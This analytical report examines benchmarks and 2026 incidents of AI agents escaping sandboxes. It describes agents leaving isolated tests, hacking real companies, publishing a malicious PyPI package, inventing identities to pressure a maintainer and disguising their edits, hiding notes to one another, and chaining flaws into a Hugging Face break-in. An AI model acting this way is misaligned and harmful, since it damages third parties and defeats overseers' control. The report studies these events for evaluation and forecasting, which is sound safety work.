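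The published results also cover only models well behind the current ones. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, which solved AISI's Zero Energy range, would probably score even closer to the maximum on SandboxEscapeBench than Mythos Preview did.

*SandboxBench*, a separate set of container escapes on the UK government's evaluation site, keeps the container the same and varies the difficulty by changing only the instructions. The medium instructions include hints about techniques and useful files, while the hard ones give only the objective. As in SOLVE, the rating depends on what the solver knows at the start.

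*AgentEscapeBench* covers stronger kinds of isolation. Models must write working exploits against real sandbox technologies, including Docker, the sandbox around web pages in the Chromium browser, and Firecracker, which runs lightweight virtual machines. The test runs each exploit on a fresh machine to check that it works, so an agent can't pass by exploiting something left over from its own session. The planned results are a grid with a row for each model and a column for each sandbox, which would let a forecaster see whether a model that can escape an ordinary container can also escape a virtual machine.

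## The 2026 test networks left open to the internet

An agent can also leave through an opening that nobody planted. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes an early case. The model o1-preview was attempting a CTF task, but its target container had failed to start. While looking for the cause, the model found a container management service that a misconfiguration had left within its reach. It used the service to start a new copy of the broken target, modified to print the flag.

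The service worked as designed, and asking it to start a container takes little skill, but the model had to work out why its target was missing and recognise what the service would let it do. OpenAI called the behaviour benign troubleshooting, but noted that when the goal proved impossible, the model gained extra access and used it in an unexpected way. This all happened on OpenAI's own test machines, whereas in 2026 agents found openings to the internet and attacked other people's systems.

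### Irregular's misconfigured tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet during tests built by Irregular and broken into the systems of three organisations. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident from January, which was found in August in transcripts that the first search missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others of similar severity.

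The four incidents had similar set-ups. Each model was given a CTF task with a fictional target and was told that it had no internet access, but not which systems were off limits. The models could in fact reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The safeguards that normally block hacking were off, as is usual when testers measure a model's full ability. In each run, one agent worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

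OpenAI also had an incident in Irregular's tests, which some summaries confuse with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI (2026) states that the two are separate, and ComplexDiscovery confirms that Irregular was not involved in the breach. Only the incident in Irregular's tests began with a network left open by mistake.

### A fictional company with a real name

One of Irregular's exercises tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a company. Irregular invented the company, but its name matched a real internet domain. Models from several developers then attacked the real site.

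Claude Opus 4.7 did so in four runs. Its container had a direct connection to the internet, so crossing the boundary took no skill. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked its intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag, then came across the real company's web application. About 25 actions later it was downloading users' email addresses, and it then read private data and deleted a user's account. The real company was evidently a much easier target than the fictional one.

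When Anthropic's researchers replayed the run and questioned Opus 4.7 at various points, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. Its favoured explanation was that the company had an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise.

The unnamed OpenAI model appeared to exploit a basic vulnerability in a real website and then used credentials it had found to operate the site. OpenAI says the model mistook the site for part of the simulation, and that the incident involved neither a zero-day nor a sophisticated escape.

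Meta's case is harder to grade. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems, and Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). According to Cyber Daily, Irregular blamed the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, so the boundary was open here too. But Meta described the weakness at the other company only as "a security vulnerability", which is too vague to show how hard it was to exploit.

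Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that the attacks on the real domain show nothing notable about any model's ability, because the site lacked common protections and most frontier models could easily exploit it. Irregular has a commercial interest in making the incidents sound minor, but Anthropic and OpenAI also describe basic techniques.

Irregular is less convincing on the number of incidents. It called the public disclosures "not materially separate incidents" because they had the same underlying cause. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that a shared cause doesn't make several incidents into one. A forecaster needs to count the incidents separately and to know how many runs produced them.

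Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about 1 in 23,500. But these figures don't measure how readily a model uses an opening, because they may include many runs in which the model solved the task as intended and had no reason to try anything else. A more useful rate would count only the runs in which the intended approach had failed and the model could reach the internet.

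### A malicious package on a public registry

Claude Mythos 5 needed credentials to get online, but it found them within the exercise and reached the internet by the 30th of its 1,881 actions. It then read a document suggesting that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software.

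The model spent most of its effort getting an account. It tried one email provider after another, looked for a phone number to register with, and tried to get money to pay for one. It published the package more than 1,300 actions after deciding on the plan. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database.

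None of this required a new vulnerability or a difficult exploit, and the final break-in depended on a stranger's badly protected scanner. The model's persistence was impressive, as it pursued one plan through more than a thousand actions and many dead ends. On Irregular's SOLVE+ profile, the operation would probably score low for finding flaws and building exploits but higher for planning. The length of the run is a poor guide to how long a person would need, because someone with an email address could have opened the account in minutes.

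It is hard to say what Mythos 5 believed. Early in its reasoning, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged. In July, Anthropic accepted this as the model's sincere belief. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements.

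Two experiments led to the change. In the first, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the run one at a time, and the copies classified 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly described the system as real for only about 1% of its actions. In the second, Anthropic replayed two points early in the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model mentioned the possibility more often but was about as likely to continue. It abandoned its original route to publishing the package only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated registry to use instead in 22% of replays.

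### Targets that stopped working

Like o1-preview's incident, the other two Claude incidents began with a target that was no longer there. An internal research model, which Anthropic thinks is about as capable as Mythos 5, worked on its task as intended until the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model could reach the internet only through the exercise's target machines, so finding the way out took some understanding of the network. It tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy. It then scanned about 9,000 possible targets and used well-known techniques to break into one company's application.

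The research model stopped when it recognised a real company's name, which Anthropic initially presented as an encouraging sign. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop may have been luck.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working, and it tried to give up seven more times. It eventually found the same way out as the research model and got into a third party's machine, where a password stored in a file gave it administrator access. In 87% of its reasoning steps, it described what it was attacking as part of the exercise.

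The Opus 4.6 incident might never have happened if the command for giving up had worked. Anthropic tested this idea on the research model by replaying that model's run and allowing it to end the task if the environment had failed. The model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Its hacking ability was the same as in the original run.

### Internet access that AISI allowed

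In late July, AISI ran 122 attempts at cyber ranges with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Unlike Irregular, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The agents used this access for purposes AISI hadn't authorised, but none tried to break out of its virtual machine, so these weren't sandbox breaches.

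In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer. When someone objected publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

These events are better evidence of the agents' inclinations than of their hacking skill, since there was no boundary to cross and the most serious attempts failed. They also show that an agent could plan and sustain a campaign of deception against real people, which AISI had not seen before. As with the Claude incidents, the agents may have had trouble finding a legitimate route. In some runs, errors in the instructions led them to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted systems, but AISI also saw the behaviour in runs with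 correct instructions.

Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off the filters against hacking. Those conditions made the attacks possible, but they don't explain why the models behaved so differently. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). If the two models had been equally likely to do so, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but some agents found and reused accounts and files that others had left online.

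### What the breaches measure

If an opening is easy to use, a model's breach rate depends mostly on how often the model chooses to use it. The clearest evidence comes from tests that change a model's willingness to do so but not its skills. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 run from the hacking phase, the model took some action against the real company in about 69% of replays. The rate fell to 23% when researchers added a notice to the company's system that access was not permitted, and to zero when the operator prohibited access directly. A record showing that the company was a long-established business made almost no difference, presumably because the model was already treating the company as real.

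Anthropic then built simulations to compare models. In one, it gave them a CTF task with no legitimate solution and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system. In another, it gave them ordinary programming tasks that they could complete only by probing or crossing a sandbox boundary.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the CTF task | Attempt to leave the sandbox in programming tasks |
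|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Neither column ranks the models by ability. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic calls the most capable of them, never tried to leave the sandbox, while the much weaker Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs. The figures depend on details of the simulations, and Anthropic doubts that they order the models precisely. Although Mythos 5.1 had a rate of zero in these simulations, Anthropic reports that a partner saw it exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment during outside testing.

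These rates could be too high or too low if the models suspected they were being tested. A model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching. But suspicion may also make a model more reckless, since every model that did something severely harmful in Anthropic's CTF simulation had described at least part of the situation as fake.

Training can also make a model more willing to attack. Anthropic simulated parts of the Hugging Face attack and kept the exploits simple so that the test would measure willingness. None of its released models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers trained to cheat on its tasks attacked in 38% of runs. Newer models aren't always less likely to attack. In September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI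 models did.

### Noticing an opening as a skill

These breaches can reasonably be read as evidence of ability as well as propensity, because an agent needs skill to notice an opening before it can use it. A weak model might not realise that an open port led anywhere. The o1-preview model had to recognise what the management service could do, and the research model had to find a route through other machines.

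A simple formula includes both factors. If an opening exists, then

chance of a breach = chance of noticing it × chance of trying to use it × chance of succeeding

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an older model notices 90% of openings, tries to use 40% of those and succeeds in 95% of its attempts. Its breach rate is 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 34%. A newer model notices 99% of openings, tries to use only 3% of those and succeeds in 99% of its attempts. Its breach rate is about 3%, even though it is better at both noticing openings and using them. A fall like the one from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 in the programming tasks could therefore occur while ability improved.

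The formula also shows when a breach is good evidence of skill. A small or old model might have only a 5% chance of noticing, so a breach should raise our estimate of its ability. A frontier model's chance is already high, so differences in how often frontier models breach a sandbox come mostly from willingness. SandboxEscapeBench supports this, since GPT-5-nano usually failed to exploit even the benchmark's most obvious misconfigurations, while the best models exploited nearly all of them.

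Accidental breaches are a poor way to measure noticing. Mythos 5 was online by its 30th action, while Opus 4.7 came across the real company only after about 1,800 actions, but the two models had different tasks and different routes out. Opus 4.7 may also have had no reason to look elsewhere until its attack on the intended target failed.

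## ExploitGym and the exploiting of published vulnerabilities

An agent that finds no insecure setting may still escape its sandbox through a published flaw that the operator hasn't patched. Unless someone has also published a complete exploit, the agent has to build one. A bug report may include an input that crashes the program, which helps a lot, but the agent still has to do much more to turn that crash into control of the machine.

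### What ExploitGym asks of an agent

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built *ExploitGym* to measure how well agents can turn a crash into an attack. Each task gives the agent a real program with a known flaw, the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The testers withhold the patch, which would show where the flaw is. The agent must make the program run code with rights the agent shouldn't have. It proves this by submitting a flag it has no legitimate way to read.

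A run counts as a success only if the model obtains the flag and a separate AI agent accepts the run. That agent reads the record and rejects the run if the model exploited a different flaw or reproduced a known public exploit.

The benchmark has 898 tasks of three types. For each one, the testers can switch standard defences on or off.

| Target | Tasks | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs, such as video and encryption software | 520 | Randomised memory addresses, and a check for overwritten memory |
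| V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript | 185 | Randomised memory addresses, and V8's own internal sandbox |
| The Linux kernel | 193 | Randomised kernel addresses, and limits on which parts of the kernel ordinary users can reach |

The kernel tasks are the closest to a sandbox breach. The agent's code runs in a restricted sandbox inside a virtual machine, and the code must exploit the kernel to read the flag.

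### The first results

Wang and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each task, with a two-hour limit and the developers' safety filters off. They ran the main experiment with the defences off, then repeated the tasks that had been solved with the defences on.

| Model | Solved, defences off | Share of 898 | Still solved, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17.5% | 45 |
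| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13.4% | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6.0% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1.7% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 1.3% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0.8% | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0.4% | 0 |

The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 83% of GPT-5.5's. The same flaw can therefore be several times harder to exploit on a well-defended system, so an investigator who knows only which CVE an agent used knows rather little about how difficult the breach was.

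The best models solved about the same share of V8 tasks as of ordinary programs, although Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder. Mythos Preview solved 21% of each, and GPT-5.5 solved 15% of the V8 tasks and 14% of the ordinary programs. Both did worse on the 193 kernel tasks, of which Mythos Preview solved 6% and GPT-5.5 solved 11%. With the defences on, Mythos Preview solved 3 of the kernel tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 8.

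Some of the scores understate ability. Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, and its records show that it often stopped early after deciding that a flaw couldn't be exploited. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. The time limit also mattered for the strongest model, Mythos Preview. In six-hour runs, Opus 4.6 solved almost nothing after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours.

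GPT-5.5's successful runs took 50 minutes on average. The median in RAND's data was 22 days, but those exploits had to work reliably for paying customers, and GPT-5.5 faced no defences. The successful runs cost about $23 each, or about $260 per success if we include the failed runs.

The agents also captured many flags through flaws other than the one supplied. Counting these, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, a much smaller gap than in their official scores. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. Less often, it concluded that the supplied flaw was useless and looked for another. The official scores exclude these runs, which makes sense in a test of exploitation because the models should all be attacking the same flaw. Someone judging whether a sandbox will hold should include them, because the agent gets out whichever flaw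 it uses.

Mythos Preview's 17.5% on ExploitGym is also far below its 74% on the published flaws in SandboxEscapeBench. SandboxEscapeBench uses flaws that have working attack code and allows much longer runs. ExploitGym specifies exactly which flaw to use, but many of its flaws come from automated crash reports, and the researchers did not have a working exploit for every task.

### The newest scores

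Developers have since reported much higher scores. The June figures below come from Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, the September figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the November figures from Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). The models with "Cyber" in their names are versions that OpenAI trained for security work.

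| Reported in 2026 | Model | ExploitGym score |
|---|---|---|
| June | GPT-5.5 | 25.95% |
| June | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% |
| September | Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% |
| September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |
| November | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 32.1% |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% |

These scores are not directly comparable with the results from May. GPT-5.5 scored 13.4% in Wang and colleagues' experiment and 25.95% in the June figures, so test conditions alone may nearly double a score. Longer runs could explain the difference, as could counting flags captured through other vulnerabilities.

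The scale seems to have changed again in August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported results from a new internal version of ExploitGym, on which GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.5-Cyber. But the 32.1% reported for GPT-5.6-Cyber in November is lower than the 39.5% reported for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, most likely because the new version is harder or its scoring is stricter.

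Comparisons within one announcement are safer, and they still show fast progress. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 12 percentage points, and GPT-6 Cyber beat its predecessor by 16. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports a larger jump on Linux, where GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them. With the same tools, GPT-5.6 Sol had built working exploits for 166.

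### The 198 tasks that no model had solved

The best model's score of 48.5% may understate its ability, because some of the tasks may have no solution. A crash shows that a program contains an error, but not every error lets an attacker take control. Wang and colleagues warned that some of the flaws they used might be unexploitable.

In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI states that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, despite many attempts. OpenAI also mentions that the benchmark contains impossible tasks, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the benchmark's builders suspected that only a few of the 198 were impossible.

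The benchmark's short history is a good reason not to assume that unsolved tasks are impossible. In the May experiments, all the models together solved 239 tasks, counting the six-hour runs. OpenAI's figure implies that by August at least one model had answered 700, so at least 461 of the tasks that no model solved in May had an answer. The two counts may not be fully comparable, since OpenAI's "correct answers" may include flags that the May researchers would have rejected. Still, most of the tasks left unsolved in May were probably solvable.

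The effect on a score is easy to work out:

success rate on solvable tasks = score ÷ (1 − share of tasks that are impossible)

GPT-6 Cyber's rate is between 48.5%, if none of the 198 tasks in question is impossible, and about 62% (48.5 ÷ 0.78), if all of them are. GPT-6 Astra's is between 42% and 54%. The correction divides both models' scores by the same number, so the ratio between them stays the same.

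The correction matters more for extrapolation. If the highest honest score is 78%, GPT-6 Cyber has 30 percentage points left to gain instead of 52, and scores will level off sooner than they would if 100% were possible. A forecaster unaware of this could mistake the leveling off for a slowdown in AI progress. The maximum is probably between 78% and 100%, and narrowing that range would require showing, task by task, whether an exploit is possible.

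Impossible tasks also leave cheating as the only way to score. The AI safety group Redwood Research found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat before the July breach had usually received an impossible task by accident.

### Earlier tests and their rates

Researchers had been testing models on published flaws for two years before ExploitGym. In *LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 15 such flaws. It exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the CVE descriptions and one (7%) when it didn't.

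In 2025, some of the same researchers released CVE-Bench, which contains 40 serious flaws in web applications. The best agents exploited 13% of them. The score was lower because the flaws and the rules for what counted as a success were different, not because agents had become worse at hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had retired CVE-Bench from its own testing because its models had saturated it.

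*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The agents exploited between 32.5% and 67.5% of them, while the best score on CVE-Bench that year was 13%. BountyBench can also vary a task's difficulty by changing how much information the agent gets about the flaw, much like the hint experiment in SandboxEscapeBench.

CyberGym, also from 2025, is much larger, with 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. The agent receives a description of a flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it, whereas ExploitGym supplies such an input at the start. The best agent in the first results succeeded on about 12% of the flaws. By June 2026, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%, according to Neowin, compared with 39.5% on ExploitGym. Most of ExploitGym's ordinary programs come from the CyberGym collection, so much of this gap is probably because taking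 control of a program is harder than making it crash.

| Test | Flaws | What the agent receives | What counts as success | Best score in the first results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 study, 2024 | 15 | CVE description | Working attack | 87% |
| CVE-Bench, 2025 | 40 | A web application, with or without a description of the flaw | One of several specified kinds of harm | 13% |
| BountyBench, 2025 | 40 | Details of a specific flaw | Working attack | 67.5% |
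| CyberGym, 2025 | 1,507 | Description and source code | Triggering the flaw | about 12% |
| ExploitGym, 2026 | 898 | Description, source code and a triggering input | Unauthorised code execution through the supplied flaw | 17.5% |

The results in the last column depend at least as much on how researchers pick flaws as on the models, so they shouldn't be read as a trend, which would put agents at their best in 2024. A small set tends to contain flaws that its builders could reproduce by hand, which favours easy ones, while a collection of automated crash reports includes many that may not be exploitable. To learn how fast agents are improving, a forecaster has to follow one test under fixed conditions, and none of these tests has stayed both useful and unchanged for long.

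### Remembering an exploit

A model that exploits a published flaw may have worked out the attack or reproduced one from its training data, which includes discussions of old flaws and sometimes complete exploits. An agent with internet access can also look these up.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* describes a clear case from ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 published flaws in V8 and leaves more defences on than ExploitGym does. Astra received the description and patch for a flaw from 2023 but failed to exploit it. It then recalled a flaw from 2024 that was also present in the old version under test, and used that one to get control. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI warns that the result may be inflated.

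To check, OpenAI built a version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. It reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, compared with its 78.5% on the original test.

Recall may not account for the whole drop. The original test gives a model full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts gains control, and partial credit for getting part of the way. OpenAI describes the results on recent flaws as rates of gaining control, which is a stricter measure. If Astra had a 39% chance of gaining control on each attempt, whatever the flaw, five independent attempts would succeed on about 92% of the flaws. The same calculation gives only 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although part of its 78.5% on the original test may be partial credit. The recent flaws might also be harder. Comparing the two models on recent flaws is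 more informative, because neither could have memorised much about them. Astra's rate on those flaws was seven times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Wang and colleagues dealt with recall in other ways. They blocked the web except for sites needed to install software, and the judge rejected copies of known exploits. They also point out that many tasks have no widely available complete solution. The kernel tasks are the most open to recall, because some come from a Google contest that publishes winning exploits with detailed explanations.

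The judges seem fairly reliable at checking which flaw an agent used. On 58 runs that human experts had also labelled, one judge agreed with the experts every time. The other made two mistakes, each time accepting an exploit for an unrelated flaw. Only the second judge checked the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, so Mythos Preview's count of 157 may be too high by a few. No judge can reliably detect when a model remembers half of an exploit and never mentions it.

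Private tasks offer another control, as long as they stay private. Recent flaws work only until the next model learns about them, so testers have to keep finding new ones. Testing on recent flaws also rules out only memory of the particular flaw. A model still knows the general methods people have used on similar flaws, but using them isn't cheating, since any human specialist knows them too.

Suppose a tester has a set of old flaws and a set of new ones that are equally hard to exploit, and a model exploits 60% of the old flaws and 40% of the new ones. If the model always succeeds when it remembers an exploit and otherwise succeeds 40% of the time, it must have remembered exploits for a third of the old flaws, since 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.6. If it had remembered none, it would have exploited 40% of the old flaws, two thirds as many as it did. Real sets of old and new flaws are never matched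 this closely in difficulty.

An operator deciding how quickly to install patches should use the higher number, because a memorized exploit breaches an unpatched sandbox just as well as a new exploit does. The lower number is better for forecasting whether the model could exploit a flaw published tomorrow. After a breach, the investigator should check whether an exploit was public before the model's training ended.

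### Chains of flaws

Attackers often need to exploit more than one flaw. In V8, for example, they may need one flaw to run code and another to leave the engine's internal sandbox. If all the flaws in such a chain are public, the chain might seem only as hard to exploit as its hardest flaw.

An example shows when this is true. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each of three easy links and a 30% chance at one hard link. With a single try at each, it completes the chain 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 22% of the time. If it can retry the easy links without limit, it will almost always get through them, so its chance of completing the chain rises to nearly 30%, the same as for the hard link alone. Longer chains are therefore much harder for an agent that crashes the system or raises an alarm when it fails, but only slightly harder for one that can fail and retry without doing either.

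This calculation leaves out the work of combining the flaws into a chain. The agent has to see that what it gains from one flaw is what it needs to exploit the next, and ratings of the separate flaws don't measure this. If a person gives the agent a list of the right flaws in the right order, that person has already done this part of the work.

The newer models did poorly on SandboxEscapeBench's two level-4 tasks, which combine a published flaw with something else on the host. This is weak evidence that combining them is a separate source of difficulty.

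ExploitBench scores the exploitation of a single flaw in stages, up to 16 points. In the first results, which gentic.news reported, GPT-5.5 averaged 5.5 points and reached the last stage on 2 of the 41 flaws. Mythos Preview, with occasional human hints, averaged 9.9 points and reached the last stage on 21. Its average was less than twice as high, but it finished about ten times as often. A model can therefore make good progress on most flaws and almost never complete an attack, and a modest improvement at each stage can greatly increase the number of completed attacks.

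Models also succeed less often on tests of longer operations than on tests of single skills. Mythos Preview passed 73% of AISI's expert tasks but completed the 32-step range in only 3 of 10 attempts. If the steps had been independent, with one try at each, it would have needed a 96% success rate per step to complete the range that often. According to Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 single-skill challenges at least once but averaged 59% on a test of multi-stage attacks. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because solving a challenge at least once is an easier standard than an average.

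BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) has 100 private tasks, each a chain of four steps in a web application, and gives credit only if the agent proves all four without hints or source code. Claude Opus 5 led with 22 tasks solved in late November, one ahead of Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These totals don't show whether the agents failed to link the steps or got stuck on one hard step. To find out, a tester could give the agent each step separately, starting from the point where the previous one ends, and compare the product of those success rates with its success rate on the whole chain.

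## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In most tests of chained attacks, a tester knows in advance that the flaws fit together. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym put together a longer chain by themselves. They left their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Some of the weaknesses were unknown flaws in commercial software, while others were logins that people had left in public view. A single grade for the whole break-in would hide these differences.

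### The agents and their task

OpenAI ran the tests without internet access. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from its own installation of Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores copies of software packages. Many of the sandboxes used the same Artifactory login.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), states that each agent was instructed to attack its target through one specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would count as a failure. Leaving the sandbox and attacking Hugging Face were the agents' own ideas. As in Irregular's tests, the filters that normally block hacking were off.

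About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the research model is similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and was trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. OpenAI lets models delegate work to one another in some training tasks, but it meant to keep the agents in these tests apart.

The agents that looked for help mostly had tasks that no model had ever solved. These tasks make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

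### From the first attempt to the break-in

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent in training tries to reach the internet through Artifactory and fails, but leaves a file there |
| May 12–13 | Agents begin leaving notes for one another on Artifactory |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory |
| July 4–6 | Heavy agent activity brings Artifactory down, and OpenAI finds the compromise and rebuilds the server |
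| July 8 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server and start a new message board |
| July 9 | Two agents separately gain full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, and one of them then gets online |
| July 10 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset |
| July 11 | Agents read secrets from a Hugging Face server and later run their own code on one |
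| July 12–13 | Agents gain administrator-level access to Hugging Face systems and copy private code |
| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to its agents' activity, and then to their role in the break-in |

The agent that made the first attempt was filling in a spreadsheet. The task linked to online documents that the agent couldn't open, and OpenAI hadn't noticed that this made the task impossible. After trying for a long time, the agent attacked one of the few other systems it could reach. Eighteen days later, other agents succeeded with the same type of attack, partly using information from the notes.

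OpenAI brought the rebuilt server online early on July 6, reported the flaw behind the June compromise to JFrog the same day, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuild.

At Hugging Face, the agents moved even faster. They ran their own code on a server about 11 and a half hours after first reading its secrets. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of machines that work together). They eventually ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. InfoQ (2026) reports that Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions by the attackers between July 9 and 13.

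Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI didn't know either, and contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials from its own investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the break-in.

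### How hard each link was

The table groups the links by type of weakness. Request forgery means getting a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf. Unsafe deserialisation means a program rebuilds objects from stored data without first checking that the data is safe.

| Link | Kind of weakness | Part in the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving notes on Artifactory | Access shared by design | Spread every later discovery |
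| Reaching the internet through Artifactory | New vulnerability: request forgery | Essential for these agents |
| Becoming an Artifactory administrator in June | New vulnerability: faulty signature check | Ended with the rebuild |
| Controlling the virtual machine around the sandbox | Not specified | Came just before one agent got online |
| Using Hugging Face accounts | Logins exposed in public | Let agents upload data |
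| Using a customer's machine at the cloud company Modal | Application that required no login, and let agents run code | Served as a base |
| Reading secrets from Hugging Face's servers | Unsafe handling of uploaded data | Essential |
| Running code on those servers | Template injection | Essential |
| Spreading through Hugging Face's clusters | Stolen credentials with broad access | Caused most of the damage |
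| Running code on Artifactory on July 13 | New vulnerability: unsafe deserialisation | Came after most of the break-in |
| Replacing a trusted file in Artifactory's cache | New vulnerability: writing to the wrong location | None |
| Taking over an OpenAI machine on July 19 | Recent public CVE in the Linux kernel | None |

Making the message board took almost no hacking skill. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login that allowed them to write files, and they used it to write messages. After OpenAI removed that login, the agents put messages in folder names, which was ingenious but didn't require a software flaw. The 14 logins were similar to an open setting, because the agent only had to find them and check that they worked.

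The public CVE was harder to use, but the agents downloaded published attack code and adapted it to their machine, which resembles a level-3 task in SandboxEscapeBench. They did this six days after the Hugging Face attack had ended, so it can't have been part of their route there. A summary of the incident that mentions "a kernel exploit" could easily give the impression that the agents wrote one from scratch.

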